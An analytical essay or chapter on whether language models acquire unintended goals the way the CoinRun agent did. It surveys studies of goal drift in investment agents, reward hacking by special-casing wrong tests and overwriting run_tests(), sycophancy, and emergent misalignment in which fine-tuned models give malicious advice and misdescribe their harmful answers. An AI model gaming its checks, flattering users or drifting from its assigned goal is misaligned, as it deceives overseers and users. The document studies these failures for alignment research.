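### Drifting away from an assigned goal

The grid runs were short, and the agent had no history that could interfere. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied agents working for a long time. They put four models in charge of investments at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. Each stock suited only one of these goals.

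In one setting, news stories and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, without instructing it to change. The drift score compares the share of the budget the agent put into the right stocks with the share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score would be 0.2. The researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds.

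In another setting, the prompt gave the agent a temporary goal, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, to pursue before returning to its main goal of cutting emissions. The temporary phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters. The researchers scored what the agent bought afterwards and whether it failed to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

| Model | Drift under pressure, plainly worded profit goal | Drift after a temporary goal |
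|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None in what it bought (240 runs); 0.72 in failing to sell, in the hardest condition |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial, and greater after longer phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without added pressure, almost none in what it bought, but increasing failure to sell |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after 16 quarters, even without added pressure |

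When the goal was to cut emissions, the scores under pressure were lower, ranging from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal, significantly reduced drift in every case. This suggests that some of the drift came from how the models interpreted the plain prompt. An investment manager whose job is to maximize profits might reasonably think that complaints from the fund's stakeholders still matter.

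The stronger prompt did not prevent drift after a temporary goal, so Arike and colleagues tested several explanations. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, which suggests that distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but erased the agent's history, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase, so that growth probably did not come from the portfolio becoming too complicated to manage.

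They favour the explanation that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test it, they replaced those actions with meaningless sentences, and the agents did worse as the number of sentences grew. The models that had drifted most before also tended to do worst here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Erasing the history gave stronger evidence that past behaviour matters, though it does not show that copying is the reason.

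This failure is mostly distraction, with some misreading of the prompt. The agent had not learned a lasting wrong goal, since erasing its history largely removed the problem. The failure is stronger evidence against the fourth premise than the useless key was, because the written goal stayed in the prompt throughout and the agent still acted against it. The cause may also be similar to Gopher's, since in both cases the model followed the examples in its context more closely than the instructions.

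### Newer agents

Better models show much less of this drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with a strongly worded profit goal. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

Many of the models did drift when they took over from an agent that had already gone wrong. Each model received the history of a GPT-4o mini run and continued it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5 mini did so only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Part of its apparent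 drift had therefore come from misunderstanding the budget.

The models recovered better in a second simulation, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a hospital queue. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task was simpler, with fewer possible actions. In a separate trading test, the system prompt and the user asked for opposite goals. Qwen followed the system prompt more often than several models that had resisted drift better, so obeying the system prompt in an open conflict does not reliably predict whether an agent will keep to its goal.

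Agents can also drift more readily toward some values than others. Arike and colleagues had noticed that their messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, giving coding agents 12 tasks and one rule to follow. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it, while comments in the code argued for better security. By step 9, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs.

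GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke the rule when it favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped a rule to pass on raw user records when comments argued for privacy, but they followed a rule that protected privacy when comments argued against privacy. By contrast, when comments called for more useful data, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke a rule against passing on records that had not been made anonymous.

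Copying past behaviour cannot explain why the agents gave way more in one direction than the other. Saebo and colleagues attribute the difference to values the models learned in training. Their evidence fits this, although they tested only three models and three pairs of values. This weakens the first premise, because part of the agent's goal did not come from the sentence it received.

This case is the closest of these to misgeneralization from training, but whether it qualifies depends on what the developers wanted. Some of the comments were presented as legal notices that banned what the rule required. A developer might well want an agent to take such a notice seriously, even though anyone who can edit the code could have made it up.

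## Language models that learn unintended aims in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model an unintended aim in more than one way. When assessing a reported case, it is most useful to ask whether training rewarded the unintended behaviour itself. The coin agent never earned a reward for running past a coin, but a model that gets full marks for rigging a test has learned the behaviour that training rewarded.

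A model that relies on a pattern in its input can look, from outside, like one that exploits a biased grader. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) calls both "shortcut reasoning" because in each case the answer fails once the researchers remove the shortcut. Only the model that relies on an input pattern resembles CoinRun.

### The answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a direct equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned maths word problems into multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at option A in all 1,266 training questions. They then used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, rewarding them for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. The reward was never wrong, but a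 model could get the same reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They also trained a control group on the same questions with the options shuffled.

On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. The version trained on questions where A was always correct got 26% right, close to chance, and chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy was 82% in the control version and 31% in the version trained with A always correct. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B is not small either, so Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models take the shortcut of choosing A.

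Many of the models could still do the arithmetic. In one example, a model had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly reached $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The table shows how often this happened, as judged by a second language model. For each wrong choice, the second model assessed whether the reasoning supported the right answer. The last column covers models trained for another 200 steps with shuffled options.

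| Model | Options shuffled | Answer always A | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemma3-1B | 31% | 27% | 29% |

The exact rates are uncertain. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with the judge's 66%. The judge also gave a high rate for Gemma3-1B without a planted shortcut. But both measures rose sharply in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, so those models had not simply lost the ability to do the maths.

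The bias towards option A also carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for the control version. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After retraining on shuffled maths questions, it still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A, down only 14 percentage points.

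The training set-up matches CoinRun's almost exactly, but the behaviour matches less closely. The coin agent used its skill at jumping and dodging to reach the wrong place, whereas these models kept an ability but didn't use it for their proxy goal, since choosing A takes no skill. The order of training may also have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before their reasoning, so they had practised choosing A many times before they could reason before answering.

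### A tag on the right answer

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, planted a written proxy in their training questions. The note "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option, and "(Reward: 0)" followed each of the others. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 common-sense questions in this format. The models learned from examples of correct answers rather than through reinforcement learning.

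When Jia and Wu moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Without the scores, the models still got 72–78% of the questions right on average. A developer who tested the models only on ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect that they followed the scores, much as nobody could detect the coin agent's proxy on ordinary levels.

Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "reward" followed it just as reliably, so the word "reward" was not responsible. When told to ignore the note, Qwen3 and Gemma still followed it on 97% and 100% of questions, respectively. This is some evidence against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that a designer can simply tell a language agent which feature matters, although Jia and Wu tried only one wording, on small models with narrow training.

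They also varied how often the note was right during training, while keeping every target answer correct. On maths questions, the models' tendency to follow the note was about halfway to its maximum when the note was wrong in roughly 6–14% of training questions, depending on the model. Moving the coin in 2% of levels had a larger effect on the coin agent, but the tasks and measures are too different for a close comparison.

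One control suggests that the training may not have created the habit from nothing. A Qwen3 model trained on general instructions, without notes, followed misleading notes 59.7% of the time, while models trained on the common-sense questions without notes did so only 12–16% of the time. Jia and Wu accept that training on the questions without notes may suppress an existing tendency to trust them, and that training with reliable notes may remove that suppression. They also warn that following a note is not evidence of an internal goal.

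A dataset can contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for models trained on ExploreToM, a set of questions that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 49.5% to over 93% on questions of that kind, but fell from 38.5% to below 33% on a different theory-of-mind test. This could be a plain capability failure, because the low score on the second test does not show that the model was competently pursuing any goal.

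### Planting the policies themselves

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model played each character about half the time.

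The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model adopted the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with label A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B. Training had never rewarded refusals, but it had rewarded the model for acting as Alice, who refused questions with label B.

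Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealized version, in which training changes only the weight w_i that the model gives to each fixed policy i. The weights come from a softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into shares that add up to 1, and training adjusts the scores to increase average reward. Suppose policies i and j both earn the highest possible reward, r*, while the model as a whole currently averages R̄. Then the ratio of their weights changes at the rate

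d/dt log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄)

If i starts out more common than j, the right-hand side is positive and i's lead grows until the average reward reaches its maximum. Two goals that earn identical reward can therefore end up with very different shares if the model pursued one more often at the start. This would help explain why an ambiguous reward does not produce an even mixture of goals. But real training also changes the policies themselves, and Barzdukas and colleagues caution that their construction may not resemble natural failures.

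### Training only on honest answers

Another experiment removed all the unintended behaviour from the training data. In 2025, Alex Turner suggested that a model might learn to hack even if every answer it trained on was honest, and a small team tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini.

The team used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, with a test that expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass such a test is to write a special case for it, which the team counted as a hack. The procedure had four steps:

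1. They asked GPT-4o-mini for solutions under a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They chose honest solutions from ten attempts at each problem, then filtered out any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the prompt that had encouraged hacking.
4. They fine-tuned the model on what remained, including the reasoning that came before each solution.

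After this training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before, and nearly as often as a model trained entirely on hacks with the encouraging prompt left in. When the team trained on the honest solutions and kept the prompt, hacking went down.

The reasoning is the most likely cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to work around the faulty tests, but decided to write the correct logic first and did so. Such thoughts were a response to an instruction in the original prompt, so training without that prompt taught the model to bring up the tests unasked.

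The team also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often before this training. Such models may have more to learn from honest examples. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

One reader objected that the judge might have missed some hacks. The team had found and removed two or three that it missed, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suspected that filtering had favoured problems that are hard to hack, where a model can only talk about hacking. Choosing among ten attempts reduces this bias, since it often yields an honest solution even to a problem that invites hacking, but it may not eliminate it.

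The comparison with a model trained on hacks is also less impressive than it sounds, because every training prompt for that model included an instruction to hack. It may mainly have learned to follow that instruction. A better control would be a model trained on the final code without the reasoning. One reader guessed that most of the effect would disappear with this control, and the team agreed that the test would be valuable.

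Others doubted that the finding was new. Training a model on its own prompted answers after removing the prompt is a known technique, and people had discussed for years how correct rewards can produce wrong goals. Turner saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that it supports only the narrower claim that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, which leaves open what happens to the hidden computations behind it.

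In terms of reward, the case falls between the two kinds. Training reinforced thinking about hacks but never reinforced a hack. The training problems also lacked the ambiguity that misled the coin agent. Each contained a wrong test, so passing all the tests and solving the problem required different code, and the examples always solved the problem. The team distinguishes its result from goal misgeneralization on these grounds, and thinks this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

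### When the hack earns the reward

Faulty rewards can produce much more hacking than this. In *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems with a loophole. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but the model's own code could overwrite that function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. It found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it overwrote the function even though its solution was correct.

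This is reward misspecification, because rigging the tests earned full marks. A version trained without the loophole rarely hacked. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in tasks where a model must find a general rule. With a weak checker, the model increasingly listed individual cases instead of stating a rule. A stricter checker removed the incentive to do this.

In the programming project, hacking still rose to 0.9% when a perfect detector removed every hacked attempt from training. Attempts that overwrote the function but also solved the problem continued to earn reward and became more common. As in the experiment with honest answers, the filtered training data still contained behavior related to hacking, though the effect here was small. Penalizing the hacks instead of discarding them kept the rate at about zero.

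A model that has learned one rewarded hack may go on to others. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo hacked 2.6 times as often on new datasets after reinforcement learning on datasets that it could hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a later test with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Training on some exploits made OpenAI's GPT-OSS models significantly more likely to use others, but Qwen models improved at the others only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack.

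Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning can lead to broad misalignment. Jia and Wu looked for the same effect in their own models, whose training answers were all correct. They asked eight open-ended questions, sampled 800 answers for each combination of model and setting, and found no misaligned answers from the models that had learned to follow the notes. This contrast would be expected if learning to cheat affects a model more broadly than learning a harmless shortcut, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

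In Anthropic's case, training rewarded the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour that followed could arise without being rewarded. That misbehaviour resembles goal misgeneralization because it went beyond what was rewarded. It still falls outside the definition, which requires a correct training signal, and fixing the reward would have removed the hacks that led to it.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

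In inoculation prompting, researchers add a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when they use the model. This is almost the reverse of the experiment with honest answers, in which such a request was deleted before training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that passed the visible test but failed others. In some runs, the training prompt asked for such code. On ordinary prompts, the models from those runs hacked less and wrote correct solutions more often than the models from the other runs. Wichers and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained to hack on request does not learn to hack without one.

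They call their training data misspecified, but in two of their four settings every training answer was correct, which makes those settings planted proxies too. In one, Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews. Every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. When the researchers reversed this pattern in the test, the model's accuracy suffered. Adding an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, during training only, recovered most of the loss. (The same dataset reappears in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), again with the exceptions filtered out of the training set.)

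The researchers had to know what the proxy was to write that instruction, and instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse. The method therefore could not help developers who had not already noticed the proxy, such as the coin always being in the same place. Prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, so developers can at least compare candidate prompts before training.

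Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. In the third setting, which involved agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Daniel Tan and colleagues found similar sensitivity in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. A prompt that mentioned malice prevented almost all of this misbehavior, while one that mentioned being evil was less effective.

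Inoculated models can still misbehave under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues' models did so even when told "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a variant that uses an invented word. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default, but 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine and 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on the internal states of two Qwen2.5 models. The prompts that brought the behaviour back most strongly put the model in a state similar to its state during inoculated training. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the idea that inoculation ties a behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

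Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic's researchers used it to stop hacking from turning into wider misalignment in a large model. In the project's own tests on Qwen3-4B, inoculation gave only modest protection against hacking, varied a lot between runs, and somewhat reduced coding performance. Preventing wider misalignment and preventing hacking are different aims, since a prompt that permits hacking might keep a model from becoming generally misaligned while it keeps exploiting the loophole.

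### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is common but harder to classify. In tests of visual reasoning in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling gave in to users on 57–78% of items. They gave in as readily about things plainly visible in the picture as about things they had to work out. But these rates don't show what caused the behaviour.

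Sycophancy is reward misspecification if people reward flattery, and there is evidence that they do. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a truthful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

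*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes how a reward model can learn to favour agreement because most of the preferred answers in its training data agreed with the user. Users are often right, so the raters may have been correct to prefer all of those answers. The reward would then be faulty because the reward model misgeneralized, as may also have happened with InstructGPT.

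A model can learn sycophancy even when training never rewards agreeing with a false claim. In Wichers and colleagues' third setting, a user proposed a solution to a maths problem, and Gemma 2B learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and work through the problem. The user was right in every training example, but after training the model also agreed with users who were wrong. "Confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user proposes" fitted the training data equally well, just as "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" did in CoinRun.

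More accurate raters would not remove this ambiguity. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a system trained to judge code using labels that are always correct may still learn to report what a human engineer would say. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes a related problem with instruction-following, where fine-tuning often fails to separate "follow the instructions" from "imitate an agreeable human".

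Since both raters and reward models can favour agreement, misspecified rewards probably explain much of the sycophancy in commercial models. Wichers and colleagues' result is good evidence that they need not explain all of it. To classify a particular model's sycophancy, its developers would have to find the training conversations in which the user was wrong and check whether agreeable or honest answers scored higher. If there were few such conversations, or the honest answers scored higher, a misspecified reward would be a poor explanation.

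## Whether the mechanism is the same in games and language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. That description fits a great many failures. The claim that language models acquire unintended aims by the same mechanism as the coin agent is more specific, and it has four premises:

1. Training leaves several goals open, because they score equally well.
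2. The learner's inductive biases decide which of them it acquires.
3. Training stores the result in the weights, and a distribution shift reveals it.
4. The behaviour it reveals is competent and directed at a goal.

### What training leaves open

Training data for language models can certainly be ambiguous. The models that learned to choose option A, and the one that learned to confirm whatever a user proposed, were trained on correct answers that fitted more than one rule. Friedl and colleagues' lemma applies to these models as well as game agents, because it describes training that starts from an existing agent, which may already know a lot about its environment.

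It is much harder to tell how often commercial training is ambiguous in this way, because a faulty reward can produce unintended behaviour without any ambiguity.

### Learners with a history

A network that learns a game from scratch starts with random weights, so any preference it has among goals must come from its architecture, the learning rule, its experience in the game, or chance. A pretrained language model has already learned about what people want from an enormous amount of text, so its preferences could also come from pretraining.

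Maze agents trained on two goals in succession fall somewhere in between. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies for just as long to reach another, such as a black ring. They put 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

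These agents never had to choose between objects during training, yet their choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second goal that had neither.

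Brown and Young's agents favoured shape over colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the gem of the right colour over the line. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their result doesn't establish a general preference for shape either.

They could predict many of the choices with a simple model, in which an agent values an object at

φ · Sw

Here φ lists the object's features and w is a set of ten numbers that training adjusts. S is the same for every agent and represents how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If w starts at zero, training on a goal with features φ also gives value to an object with features φ′. As a share of the goal's own value, this is

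(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

Suppose S has a weight of 2 for shapes and 1 for colours, with no confusion between features. After training on a red cross, the agent values a black cross at 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring at 1/5. If it then trains on the black cross, only a fifth of the value is left to learn, so "black" gains a fifth of what it would in a fresh agent. Brown and Young saw this effect in their mazes, where a feature the agent already valued hindered the learning of a new one.

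The model, fitted only to agents with one goal, successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well. An agent's earlier learning clearly affects which goal it acquires next, even in a small network not trained on text.

### Characters learned from text

On the persona account, a language model's training history matters because the model learned many characters from it. Marks and colleagues predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that input. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also say that the United States has 38 states, because a nineteenth-century speaker would say both.

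The account's most important application is to emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

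When trained on bad advice, GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree whether or not it had first learned to refuse harmful requests. This suggests that bad advice does more than undo a model's safety training.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona, or as "AntiGPT".

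Fine-tuning a model on insecure code does not determine how broad a goal it learns. The examples fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user whenever possible", and the fine-tuned model behaves more like it has the second goal. This is goal misgeneralization if the trainers want the narrow goal. In practice, though, Wang and colleagues expect the problem to come from careless data, deliberate poisoning or supervisors who miss wrong answers. The training signal is flawed in all three cases, so misspecification would be the initial cause even if the model then generalized too broadly.

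### Features behind the misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. Ten had an especially strong influence on misalignment.

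In ordinary text, the strongest feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

The researchers selected these ten features for their effect on misalignment, so that effect is not surprising. The ordinary text that activates the features is more informative, because the researchers did not select for it. It supports the view that fine-tuning drew on something the model had learned in pretraining. There is no comparable evidence for the coin agent, whose network apparently never learned to represent coins well.

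But the toxic persona feature is only part of the explanation. Turning it up increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while turning up one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways.

### A bad character or a damaged one

If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, that character should be recognisable across tasks. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad data. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and had it say whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI.

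| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When asked which of two answers was its own, the insecure-code model chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

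These models could have adopted a malicious character who lies about itself, but an explanation that allows for such lies fits both confession and denial, so it can't predict which will occur. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the traits behind harmful behaviour can change without a change in those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the two sets of traits corresponded to nearly independent directions in each model's internal activity.

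In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a morality questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, as 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, the internal states for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer independent directions after training on insecure code.

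Scores on a general knowledge test showed no detectable loss, so the models had not simply broken down. However, they became less consistent when answering the same question in the role of the same person. On average, their measured consistency fell by 75%, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of that loss came from fine-tuning in general.

Changing how a model describes itself is a more direct test than observing it. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. The researchers then trained models to tell their own summaries of news articles from Claude's.

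After training on unpopular tastes in art, GPT-4.1 had an average misalignment score of 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Then training it to recognise its own writing brought the score back close to 0.03, but so did training it on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions.

Self-recognition had a clearer advantage when it was applied before the harmful training. In GPT-4.1, it was the only one of these treatments that reduced all four measures of misalignment. In Qwen2.5-32B, training first on correct financial or medical advice made later training on risky financial advice more harmful.

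Tagade and colleagues also trained Qwen and Seed-OSS models on the summaries with random labels. This training worsened misalignment whether it came before or after training on the harmful data. They read this as evidence that a confused identity contributes to misalignment. But random labels might also teach a model that its answers need not be correct. A control with random labels on an unrelated task would help separate the two explanations.

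Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is better understood as the breakdown of an aligned character than as the adoption of a coherent evil one. The evidence weakens the simplest persona account, in which a model swaps one consistent character for another. It doesn't refute the broader idea that fine-tuning acts on characters learned from text, which still explains why fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art or wrong advice about cars would change a model's behavior in unrelated areas.

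### What the weights keep

The coin agent's weights did not change during testing, so its tendency to run past the coin must already have been in them. Some failures of language-model agents, however, depend on the text in the model's context. The trading agents that drifted from their assigned goal largely recovered when researchers erased their history, and Gopher took its rule about asking questions from examples in the prompt.

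Emergent misalignment is more like the coin agent's case because it comes from changes to the weights and appears on questions unlike those in training. But ordinary questions may not reveal it. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code usually identified itself correctly, but Tagade and colleagues found that its answers became confused when they asked it to format its responses as a Python string.

Changes to the weights can also begin before any misbehaviour appears. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. They saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

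### Consistent aims and scattered errors

The coin agent fails in a consistent way, by running to the end of the level. If language models fail differently each time they attempt a task, there may be no wrong goal to find. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same over repeated attempts at a task, and variance is the part that changes. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always chooses the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors show no consistent tendency.

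The researchers took at least 30 samples per question on most tasks, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions produce scattered errors, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar.

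The results for model size were less clear. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

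In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that as tasks get harder, incoherence rather than systematic misalignment increasingly dominates failures. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that their measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. The measure is a ratio, so a model that makes hardly any errors could still have a high score.

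Suppose a model passes a test with probability p, and a failure counts as an error of 1. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of this error due to variance, is therefore p. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9 and one that passes once in ten scores 0.1, so the first counts as less coherent, although people would not normally describe it that way.

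RobertM also pointed out that a small model may be biased because it lacks the ability to do better, which is different from having the wrong aim. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell as models got larger in four of five groups of questions. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The researcher said they had studied only whether errors are consistent across samples.

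The finding about longer reasoning is more secure, but its cause is uncertain. Another critic suggested that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify fewer of a question's possible answers than a long one can. In that case, the pattern would come partly from the questions rather than the models.

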